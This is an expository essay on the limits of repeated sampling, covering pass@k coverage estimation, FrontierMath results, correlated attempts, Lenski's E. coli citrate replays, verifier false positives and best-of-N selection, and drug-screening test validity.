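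With only one attempt per problem, no choice of curve can reveal how the chance of success varies between problems. For example, every problem on one test might have a 1/2 chance of being solved on each attempt, while on a second test half the problems are certain to be solved and half are impossible. A system that gets one attempt per problem scores about 50 percent on both tests, and adding more problems only makes that figure more precise. A second attempt at each problem would raise coverage to 75 percent on the first test and leave it at 50 percent on the second.

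Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, proved a general version of this. When every problem in a large pool gets n attempts, the counts of successes determine coverage for up to n attempts. For more than n attempts, they usually leave a range of possible values, however large the pool. Coverage after k attempts depends on the averages across problems of p, p², p³, up to p^k, where p is a problem's chance of success per attempt, but the counts determine these averages only up to pⁿ.

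Singh and Singh measured how wide the range is using data released by Brown and colleagues, with 10,000 attempts per problem. They calculated the lowest and highest failure rates after 1,000 attempts that were consistent with the results of just 16. In their four cases, the highest rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. For one model on a set of competition mathematics problems, the range was 0.003 to 7.6 percent, and the estimate from all 10,000 attempts was 3.1 percent. With 64 attempts per problem, the range shrank to between 3.08 and 3.19 percent, so a moderate number of extra attempts can sometimes make the estimate much more precise.

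One of the four cases was a set of 140 programming problems, and the model had failed all 10,000 attempts at 87 of them. By the 3/n rule, its chance on each of these was below about 0.03 percent, but even that many attempts can't show whether the chance was zero or just very small, so the person doing the calculation has to choose. If the 87 are treated as impossible, 71.3 percent of the set would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, compared with 67.8 percent if each is given a chance of about 1 in 20,000 and the other problems are adjusted in the same way.

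Assumed curves can also err in the other direction, badly underestimating the share of problems left unsolved. On a set of school arithmetic problems, a beta distribution fitted to a model's 64 attempts per problem implied that 0.001 percent would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The real share was around 0.2 percent, nearly all of it from one problem that the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. Its chance of solving each of the other problems was above 20 percent per attempt.

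### GPT-5 on FrontierMath

In October 2025, Epoch AI ran a direct test of how far repetition could take the models of the day. It used FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours. The answers are mostly large numbers or complicated expressions, so a model can't score by guessing. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 problems:

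| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Coverage | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Some earlier work suggested that each doubling of runs adds about the same amount to coverage, but on FrontierMath the gain shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling. Extrapolating this trend, Epoch AI projected a final gain of half a point and guessed that GPT-5's coverage would never reach 50 percent, though it could not rule out very slow growth without limit.

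As a check, it picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. GPT-5 had already failed 32 times on each problem, so by the 3/n rule, with n = 132, its chance per attempt on any one of them is below about 2.3 percent. If the average chance across the ten had been above 0.3 percent, at least one of the 1,000 new attempts would probably have worked. But ten problems are a small sample. Even if 100 more tries would have solved a quarter of the unsolved problems, a random ten would have included none of those about 6 percent of the time.

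Epoch AI acknowledged that the experiment couldn't distinguish a chance of zero from a small one. In its example, a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, so its chance per attempt is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The model would need 709 attempts for an even chance of success. If all ten problems had been like this, the 1,000 extra attempts would still have produced no solutions 38 percent of the time.

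Epoch AI also pooled its results across models. In 127 runs, the models together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57 percent, and by a rough estimate they would have stayed below 70 percent however many times they were run. GPT-5 solved only one problem in its 32 runs that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent did slightly worse than GPT-5 on a single run, at 27 percent, but it could search the web. In 16 runs it reached 49 percent and solved 14 problems that no other model had, so access to a new source of information added more than repetition did.

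A later discovery weakens the evidence for a ceiling. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. In the part that GPT-5 had attempted, it corrected 123 problems and removed five, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, a model that solves it correctly scores nothing, however often it tries. If no model could score on any faulty problem, GPT-5 could have scored on only about 160 problems, and its 134 successes would be more than 80 percent of them. The real effect was probably smaller, because a model may still give the expected answer to a faulty problem. Even so, faulty problems would have been more common among the unsolved ones, and the ten problems in the extra test all came from the unsolved ones.

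### Better systems against more attempts

Newer models soon passed the level at which GPT-5 had seemed to stall. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the original version of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, which is more than GPT-5 had managed in 32 runs. By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath had reached 94 percent, as Todd reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 46 percent because of the corrections to the benchmark. The comparison with GPT-5.4 Pro doesn't have this problem, and it also suggests that a better system helps more than extra attempts.

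Epoch AI's example of a solution in steps suggests why. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 50 to 80 percent, its chance of completing all ten steps rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 9. This is worth as much as 110 times more attempts, and the advantage grows with the length of the solution:

| Steps in the solution | Attempts for a 95% chance, each step 50% likely | Attempts for a 95% chance, each step 80% likely |
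|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 3,070 | 27 |
| 20 | About 3.1 million | About 260 |
| 30 | About 3.2 billion | About 2,400 |

The example assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that one mistake ruins the attempt. A real model can sometimes notice an error and go back. Still, the example shows how a slightly better system can routinely solve a problem that is hopeless for its predecessor. A system's chance of solving a problem within 100 attempts is therefore poor evidence of how its successors will do in a single attempt.

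More attempts help with problems at the edge of a system's ability. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on a separate set of 48 harder problems, and in one of those runs it solved a problem that no model had solved before. Ten attempts were enough because the new model's chance of solving that problem was no longer tiny.

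## Whether copies of a system make independent attempts

The extra runs of GPT-5.4 were worth making only because each could turn out differently from the last. The second premise of the argument from repetition requires this, since it gives every new attempt a fresh and equal chance of success. Whether copies of a system meet this requirement depends on what we mean by calling the system reproducible.

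A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so its results are reproducible in the laboratory sense. Running a million copies on the same input therefore amounts to only one attempt. An operator can make a language model behave in nearly this way by having it always choose the most likely next token.

A pair of dice is reproducible in another sense. Nobody can make the dice repeat a particular roll, but the chance of a double six is the same every time. The argument from repetition needs a system like this, whose results can vary between attempts while its chance of success stays the same.

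An attempt can be new without being random. Maisy's plan for the three-digit safe involves no randomness, but each try is new because she enters a different code. A deterministic program can search the same way if its operator keeps changing the input.

### A shared blind spot

Copies that draw their own random numbers can still fail together. Suppose a team wants a model to prove a theorem, and there is an even chance that the model has a blind spot, such as a gap in its training that keeps it from ever trying the right kind of argument. If it does, every copy will fail on every attempt. Otherwise, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success.

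Before the first attempt, its overall chance of success is 0.5 percent. If the team treats 1,000 attempts as independent, each with this chance, it will calculate a 99.3 percent chance of at least one proof (1 − 0.995^1000). The true chance is ½ × (1 − 0.99^1000), or about 50 percent.

| Attempts | Chance of a proof if the team assumes independence | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
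| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | 50% |

The two columns hardly differ for the first ten attempts, so a small trial would not expose the mistake.

The actual chance of success per attempt is either 0 or 1 percent, and the attempts would be independent if the team knew which. The team mistakenly puts the average of the two into a formula that needs the actual chance. As long as the team doesn't know which is right, each failure is evidence of a blind spot. The probability of a blind spot rises from 50 to 73 percent after 100 failures, and to above 99 percent after 500.

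Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove a general version of this. If the order of the attempts doesn't matter and they could continue forever, any correlation between them makes coverage lower than the formula for independent attempts predicts from the average chance. The proof uses the curve (1 − p)^n, the chance that n attempts all fail, which bends upward as p varies if there are two or more attempts. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of such a curve is at least its height at the average p. In the example, the chance of 1,000 failures is 100 percent with the blind spot and 0.004 percent without it, which averages to about 50 percent. At the average p of 0.5 percent, the curve gives 0.7 percent.

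Some kinds of dependence help a searcher, as when Maisy crosses off wrong codes. If she forgot her earlier tries and dialled three-digit codes at random, her chance of opening the safe within 1,000 tries would fall from 100 to 63 percent. Bay and Yearick's theorem doesn't cover her tries when she crosses off codes, because she runs out of codes and can't continue forever.

A small correlation can do a lot of damage. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between any two attempts is only about 0.005, on a scale where 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. Bay and Yearick also give a formula for the number of independent attempts that n correlated ones are worth:

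effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation, and the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 199 in the example. But 199 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of finding a proof, while the chance from endless correlated attempts approaches only 50 percent. The formula measures how precisely a set of attempts can estimate a success rate, and Bay and Yearick warn against applying it to coverage.

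They also looked for correlation in published records of a small model from 2024, which had made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems in each of five sessions. The success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, giving a correlation of 0.0007. Differences in difficulty between problems produced a much larger correlation, about 0.4. Running the model again on the same problem was therefore much like making another independent attempt with the same chance of success. But all five sessions used the same model, so they would have shared any blind spot, which would have appeared as a success rate of zero in every session.

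### Spreading attempts over different systems

A team that fears a blind spot can divide its attempts among systems that may not share it. Suppose each system independently has a 50 percent chance of having a blind spot, and a system without one has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof on each attempt. With 1,000 attempts divided equally among the systems, the chance of a proof is 50 percent with one system, 75 percent with two and 98 percent with ten. Even if the second of two systems has only half the first's chance per attempt, an equal split still gives 73 percent.

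Real systems share many of their weaknesses, so the gain is usually smaller than it would be if their attempts were independent. Bay and Yearick cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine language models judged other models' answers. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made nine votes worth about two independent votes. A system with a different source of information can add more, as ChatGPT Agent did on FrontierMath with its web search.

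### How alike the outputs are

Independent attempts can still be very similar. A die weighted to land on six four times out of five gives independent rolls, most of which are sixes. This matters in a search because repeating a failed idea adds nothing. On the mathematics problems in Bay and Yearick's records, the 256 attempts in a session typically had no more variety than 13 equally common answers would.

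*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) studied the answers of more than 70 language models to 100 open-ended requests. Each answer's meaning was represented as a list of numbers, and similarity was measured by how closely the lists matched, with 1 as a perfect match. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, sometimes sharing whole phrases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the paper reported two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

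Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, but there were also many rare comparisons, such as glaciers, which appeared in 2.9 percent. Someone who sent the request 100 times, each time to one of these models at random, would have about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one glacier. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

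They argued that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it sounds. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, but two answers to the same request score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some of the repetition is still real, because pairs of answers in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. It is unknown whether people would give more varied answers. The team tried to collect answers from paid volunteers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

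Models also repeat the same choices in other tests. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models took a test that rewards unrelated words, and on average each model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), a study of 1.1 million poems by 16 models, describes the same reliance on stock words and rhymes. But the most common choices varied with the model and the prompt, and every model also had a long tail of rarer ones.

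Rewording a request can make a model's answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase could have been due to chance. The two methods in *CreativityNeuro*, which adjust a model's internal settings, reduced similarity between answers by 2 to 7 percent. None of these results shows that the new answers were better. Changes that add variety but make each attempt less competent may lower the chance of success.

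### Rerunning evolution

Biologists have rerun evolution to test whether the chance per attempt stays constant. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold over six or seven generations. It also freezes samples every 500 generations. The bacteria revive when thawed, so anyone with a sample can restart a population from that point.

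The liquid contains a little glucose and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, explains that citrate keeps iron dissolved so that the bacteria can absorb it. *E. coli* cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because it cannot bring the citrate into the cell. Any population that gained this ability would have a large new food supply.

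For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations evolved the ability to use citrate. Each went through billions of mutations, and *E. coli* has only about 4.6 million letters of DNA, so each had probably undergone every ordinary one-letter change many times. By generation 31,500, about 0.5 percent of the cells in one population could use citrate weakly. Their share rose to 19 percent and then fell to 1.1 percent. Soon after generation 33,000, cells that used citrate much better took over, and the population grew several times larger.

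Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations. The trait might have needed an extremely rare mutation that was equally likely in any population at any time, and one population was lucky. In that case, cells from every period should produce citrate users at the same rate. Alternatively, earlier mutations might have raised the chance in that population, an example of historical contingency. Later cells should then produce citrate users more often than earlier ones.

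The researchers ran three sets of replays. In the first, they restarted 72 populations from 12 points in the population's history and let them evolve for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, they spread cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited 59 days in the second set and 45 in the third. The third set was by far the largest, with about 40 trillion cells.

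| Set | Replays | Citrate users evolved | Average starting generation expected with a constant chance | Average starting generation of the successes | Probability of a result this late with a constant chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72 | 4 | 24,917 | 31,750 | 0.9% |
| Second | 340 | 5 | 28,382 | 32,100 | 0.07% |
| Third | 2,800 | 8 | 22,571 | 27,563 | 8% |

They calculated the probabilities in the last column by shuffling the successes among the replays a million times and counting how often the average starting point was at least as late as the observed one. The third set is weak evidence by itself, partly because one strain from generation 20,000 produced two of its eight successes. For all three sets together, the probability was below 0.01 percent. None of the 17 successes came from the original strain or from cells of the first 15,000 generations, although 852 of the replays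 started from these.

Even in later cells, the chance of evolving citrate use remained tiny. Blount, Borland and Lenski found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, which by the 3/n rule put the chance below 3.6 in 10 trillion per cell per generation. For later strains that had already succeeded in a replay, they estimated it at 6.6 in 10 trillion. The margin of error on that estimate includes values below the original strain's limit, so the timing of the successes is better evidence that the chance had risen. The later strains regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose at the same rate as the original strain, so they had not simply become more prone to mutation.

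The trait itself came from a copying error. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) found that a duplicated stretch of DNA had put a silent gene for a citrate transporter under the control of a switch that works when oxygen is present. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, bacteria in this population had earlier adapted to feed on acetate released by other cells. This seems to have made access to citrate slightly useful instead of harmful. The earlier mutations therefore affected whether a citrate user would survive, as well as how often one appeared.

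"Running the system again" can mean restarting it from the beginning or from a saved state, and the chance of success may be very different. Suppose a discovery takes two steps, each with a one in a thousand chance of success. Someone who has to get both right in a single attempt needs a million attempts on average, but someone who can save the first step and continue from there needs only about 2,000. This requires knowing what to save, a problem Lenski's laboratory avoided by freezing samples of every population on a fixed schedule.

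### The same trait in nine weeks

The trait can appear much faster under other conditions. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants. The first steps took as few as 12 generations, and improved versions appeared within 100. Some cultures had only citrate as food. Others also had a little glucose or glycerol, and the researchers left these for a week before moving 1 percent into fresh liquid. In Lenski's daily cultures, a citrate user has less than a day to grow on citrate after the glucose runs out, but in the weekly cultures it has several days. Lenski's original strain gained the trait within 63 days, including once in a liquid with the same amounts of glucose and citrate that Lenski used.

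Van Hofwegen and colleagues found the same class of mutations as Lenski's group and concluded that the trait's rarity was "an artifact of the experimental conditions". In *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, a commentary in the same journal, Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) also asked whether interrupted selection, rather than history, caused the long delay.

Blount and Lenski replied in an essay on Lenski's blog. According to Sandwalk (2016), another biology blog, the essay addressed both the speed of the new results and the criticism of contingency. In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) still held that citrate use depended on earlier mutations, citing the replays and the fact that only one of the twelve populations had evolved it in more than 65,000 generations. The critics Minnich and Hovde (2025) accept in *Evolutionary poker lacks a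 full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no further citrate users have arisen in Lenski's experiment.

These findings are compatible, because the chance of success per attempt depends on the conditions as well as the system. The 2016 experiments show that *E. coli* doesn't need 30,000 generations of preparation to use citrate. History may still have mattered in Lenski's flasks, since the experiments didn't include a comparison of early and late cells under his daily routine.

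The lack of other food cannot be the only cause of the difference either. Citrate was the only food on the plates in 2008, yet the original strain failed in all 480 of the cultures used to estimate its mutation rate. Perhaps the weekly cultures did better because each transfer brought several generations of growth, which let partly adapted cells multiply and mutate again.

Van Hofwegen and colleagues also tested a strain that had lacked the citrate transporter gene from the start. It never produced a cell that could use citrate, and a thousand more flasks of it would probably have failed too, because every cell lacked the same gene.

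## Recognising a success among many failures

Lenski's laboratory could hardly miss its success, because the population that evolved to use citrate grew several times larger. The third premise of the argument from repetition is that someone or something will always recognise a success. But in most searches, a person, program or experiment has to separate the successes from the failures, and any of these verifiers can make mistakes. The rarer the successes, the more damage a false positive (a failure that the verifier accepts) can do.

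Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, and the verifier accepts every real success but also one failure in a thousand. A million attempts will then produce about one real success and about 1,000 accepted failures, and the searcher can't tell which is which. About 99.9 percent of the accepted results are wrong, even though the verifier rejects 99.9 percent of failures.

### Why more attempts don't improve the odds

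Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a real success, and f the chance that it accepts a failure. On average, N attempts yield Npt accepted successes and N(1 − p)f accepted failures, so

share of accepted results that are real = Npt / (Npt + N(1 − p)f) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

N cancels. In the example, the share is 0.1 percent however long the search goes on:

| Attempts | Real successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share real | Chance of at least one real success |
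|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.1% | Practically 100% |

More attempts do make it likelier that a real success is somewhere among the accepted results, which helps a searcher who can afford to examine them all more closely. They don't help one who has to pick a result and use it. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact chance that a result picked at random from the accepted ones is real:

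(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

Here s is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt. The first factor is the share from the previous formula. The second is the chance that the verifier has accepted something by attempt N. This chance approaches one as N grows, so the first factor is the upper limit on the product. The same limit applies to a searcher who stops at the first accepted result. In the example, they will stop after about a thousand attempts on average, almost always with a wrong answer.

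Wrongly rejecting a success usually does less harm than wrongly accepting a failure. If a verifier rejects half of all real successes at random but never accepts a failure, the searcher needs about twice as many attempts but can trust any success the verifier accepts.

A second test can raise the odds that a result is real, which more attempts can't do. Each test a result passes multiplies those odds by t/f, which is 1,000 in the example. The odds start at one to a million and rise to one to a thousand after the first test, to even after a second test of the same quality, and to a thousand to one after a third. Later tests can be expensive because few results reach them. If the first test costs a cent and the second costs $100, testing a million attempts costs $10,000 in the first round and about $100,000 in the second. Giving every attempt the $100 test would cost $100 million.

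This multiplication works only if the tests make their mistakes independently. Iyengar examined eight language models that had judged another model's answers to competition mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. One call to a random judge accepted 51 percent of the wrong answers and 93 percent of the right ones. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 53 percent and 95 percent, so t/f fell slightly. On a set of difficult science questions, nine calls accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than one call, and 7 percent more right ones. Asking more judges helps when most of them reject a typical wrong answer, but when most of them accept it, asking more makes the vote more likely to accept it too.

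### What different verifiers establish

A proof checker comes closest to a verifier with no false positives. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against basic rules of logic. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A searcher can therefore generate millions of attempted proofs and trust the logic of any that pass.

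However, passing Lean's check proves only the formal statement. According to Lean's reference manual, a check is meaningful if one believes that this statement matches its intended meaning. A mismatch can be easy to miss. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning.

Large searches make such slips more serious, because a faulty statement may be much easier to prove than the intended one. Suppose a team translates 1,000 open problems into Lean and makes ten slips, each making a hard problem trivial. If a model can solve all ten of those and only one of the other 990, Lean will correctly accept 11 proofs, but ten of them will be useless because they prove the wrong statements.

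A successful check doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct either. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked the model to write it in Lean. The proof relied on the false factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct one, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The researchers also found places where OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations and its Lean code prove different bounds.

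Software tests run automatically and take little effort, but they check only some of the inputs a program might receive. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example in which a program had to pick out the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution wrongly converted decimals to whole numbers, but passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

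Stroebl and colleagues had models write at least 200 programs for each problem in a standard set. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to check which programs were really correct. For many weaker models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single untested program from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, so no number of further attempts could have made those models as accurate as GPT-4o.

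Programs that passed were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. On the same problems, Iyengar found that wrong programs passed more often when they came from stronger models, with the rate rising from 1.5 percent for a small early model to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Both results can hold because a strong model's mistakes are harder to detect but also rarer. If a strong model is right 90 percent of the time and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 3 percent of its accepted programs will be wrong. If a weak model is right 5 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 22 percent of its accepted programs will be wrong. Anyone who replaces the model in a search therefore needs to measure the verifier's errors again.

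Expert review can catch mistakes that no program looks for, but it is slow. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe a search from December 2025 in which Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, worked on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. The team didn't have enough experts to grade 700 answers, so an AI verifier reduced them to 212. Mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200:

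| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but for a question Erdős did not intend | 50 | 25% |
| Valid and answering the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the last 13, only four seemed to be new, and the other nine had solutions in earlier publications. Checking whether an answer was new and addressed the intended question took the experts longer than checking the mathematics. They also disagreed, as when four of five mathematicians accepted a proof, the fifth thought a step was too loose, and discussion didn't settle it. Newer models make fewer mathematical errors, but an error-free proof can still answer the wrong question. In an exchange with Asher on the Lean community's forum (Myers and Asher, 2026), Myers thought that having AI systems formalise their own work could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 valid ones, but would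 help less in deciding whether the valid ones had proved anything interesting.

Outside mathematics and software, verifying a result usually requires an experiment. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to reproduce 53 prominent findings in laboratory cancer research and succeeded with six. *Managing risks in drug discovery* reports that most of the projects researchers reviewed at the drug company Bayer ran into discrepancies with the published data, but cautions that "reproducibility" has no precise definition.

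Another paper is titled *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?* The formula for accepted results shows why it might be. Suppose one hypothesis in 100 is true, and an experiment confirms 80 percent of true hypotheses and 5 percent of false ones. Only 14 percent of the confirmed hypotheses will be true, even if every scientist is careful and honest. Amgen's 11 percent is close to this, but careless work or selective publication could produce the same figure.

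Clinical trials measure whether a treatment helps patients, which is what drug developers want to know. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of appearing effective in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of appearing effective in two independent trials. But trials are far too slow and expensive to run on every compound in a library of a million.

| Verifier | Evidence about its errors | Cost of checking one attempt |
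|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost none in the logic, but the formal statement may be wrong | Computer time, plus an expert to read the statement |
| Software tests | 1.5 to 31 percent of wrong programs passed in one comparison of models | Usually a few seconds of computer time |
| One language-model judge | Accepted about half of the wrong answers to competition problems | One more run of a model |
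| Expert review | Experts split four to one on one proof | Hours or weeks of a specialist's time |
| Laboratory study | 47 of 53 prominent cancer findings could not be reproduced | Weeks or months of laboratory work |
| Clinical trial | About 2.5 percent of useless drugs pass one trial | Years, and often millions of dollars |

### How extra attempts can do harm

Making more attempts doesn't change the share of accepted answers that are correct on a single problem, but it can lower that share across a mixed set of problems. For example, a model might solve an easy problem half the time and a hard one once in a thousand attempts. Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones, and the searcher keeps the first accepted answer for each problem. With one attempt per problem, about 3 percent of accepted answers will be wrong, because nearly all accepted answers will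 be to the easy problem. With thousands of attempts, the searcher will have an accepted answer to both problems, and the answer to the hard one will be wrong 91 percent of the time. This raises the overall share of wrong answers to 46 percent.

Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their programming experiment. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted but wrong program a penalty, with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they reported. With that penalty, an accepted answer is worth having only if it is at least 80 percent likely to be right, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. If the penalty is large enough, the best number of attempts is zero.

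The models in that experiment are now obsolete, but the ceiling remains for any model as long as the verifier accepts some wrong answers. A searcher can often reduce these errors by setting a stricter standard. This also rejects more good answers, but extra attempts can replace them. In Iyengar's data on an AI agent that repaired software, one attempt per fault fixed 32.5 percent of the faults. Discarding the repairs that a verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1 percent, because the verifier rejected some good repairs and the agent had no second try. With four or more attempts per fault, a strict standard was the better choice. Repetition is therefore most useful when the searcher can make the verifier stricter as the number of attempts grows.

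### Choosing the best-scoring attempt

Many searches score every attempt and keep the highest-scoring one, rather than accepting or rejecting each one. This works well until the search is large enough to include attempts that score highly because of flaws in the scoring.

Suppose a team wants a fast program and ranks attempts by measured speed. One attempt in 100 is a good program that scores 10. One in 100,000 triggers a fault in the timer and scores 11, although the program is useless. Every other attempt scores less than 10. The team ends up with a good program if at least one attempt is good and none triggers the fault, which has probability

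(1 − 0.00001)^N − (1 − 0.01001)^N

| Attempts | Chance that the top scorer is a good program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 690 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 million | 0.005% |

The best stopping point is about 690 attempts. By then, the team has a good program in nearly every case, and further attempts mainly raise the chance that the fault will appear. Someone who tested the method with 1,000 attempts would see it succeed 99 percent of the time and might wrongly conclude that a million would be safer.

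Not every imperfect score behaves like this. Iyengar proved that, as N grows, the chance of choosing a correct answer approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. More attempts therefore help if the top scores come mostly from correct answers, but eventually hurt if they come mostly from wrong ones. When quality and score both follow bell curves and are positively correlated, the expected quality of the top scorer keeps rising, though slowly. The problem arises when errors in the score have a heavier tail than quality does, because an extreme score is then more likely to reflect an extreme error than an extremely good answer.

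In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tried to combine many poor scores into a better one. Their method, Weaver, combines language-model judges with reward models, which are trained to score answers. The best and worst of these verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 percentage points in how often they picked a correct answer, so a simple average gave the bad ones too much influence.

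Finding the right weights normally takes thousands of answers that people have already marked. Weaver needs very few, because it infers each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. If two verifiers make independent errors, how often they agree depends only on their accuracies and the share of correct answers. With enough verifiers, there are enough pairs to solve for the accuracies. Using Weaver to choose among repeated attempts by a 70-billion-parameter model raised the average score across several sets of problems by 14.5 points over a single attempt, to 87.7 percent. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores kept nearly all of its accuracy and cut the computation for checking by up to 99.97 percent.

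The assumption of independent errors is the weak point, since some wrong answers in the Weaver project's own data fooled six of eight judges. When Iyengar used Weaver's score to pick the best of 4 to 64 answers, the pick was correct 86 to 93 percent of the time on competition mathematics, compared with about 81 percent for the judges. On the science questions it was correct only about 43 percent of the time, worse than a single call to a judge. A searcher would need to test the score on marked answers from each new field before relying on it.

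### The quality of tests in drug discovery

The drug industry has spent decades making more attempts, with disappointing results. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and automated screening later cut the cost of testing them tenfold. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that worse tests could have cancelled out the gains in speed.

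In their model, every compound has a score Y on some test, such as an experiment on cells or mice, and a value R in patients. Both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. A company develops the compounds that score above a threshold y, and a compound succeeds if its value in patients is above another threshold r. The share of developed compounds that succeed is

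P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Screening more compounds lets the company raise y, for example by developing only the best in 10,000 instead of the best in 1,000. Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, this tenfold increase improved the share of successes less than raising the correlation by 0.1 did. Sometimes a change of 0.1 in the correlation could offset a hundredfold difference in the number of compounds screened. When the correlation was very low, screening more compounds made almost no difference.

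A simpler calculation with the same bell curves shows why. If a company develops only the top-scoring compound, that compound's expected value in patients is the correlation multiplied by the expected top score, with both value and score measured in standard deviations from the average. The expected top score is 3.2 among 1,000 compounds, 3.9 among 10,000 and 4.9 among a million. With a correlation of 0.5, the top scorer among 1,000 compounds has an expected value of 1.6. Raising the correlation to 0.6 increases this to 1.9. To get the same improvement with the old test, the company would have to screen about 12 times as many compounds. If the correlation starts at 0.3, raising it by 0.1 gives the same improvement as screening about 75 times as many compounds.

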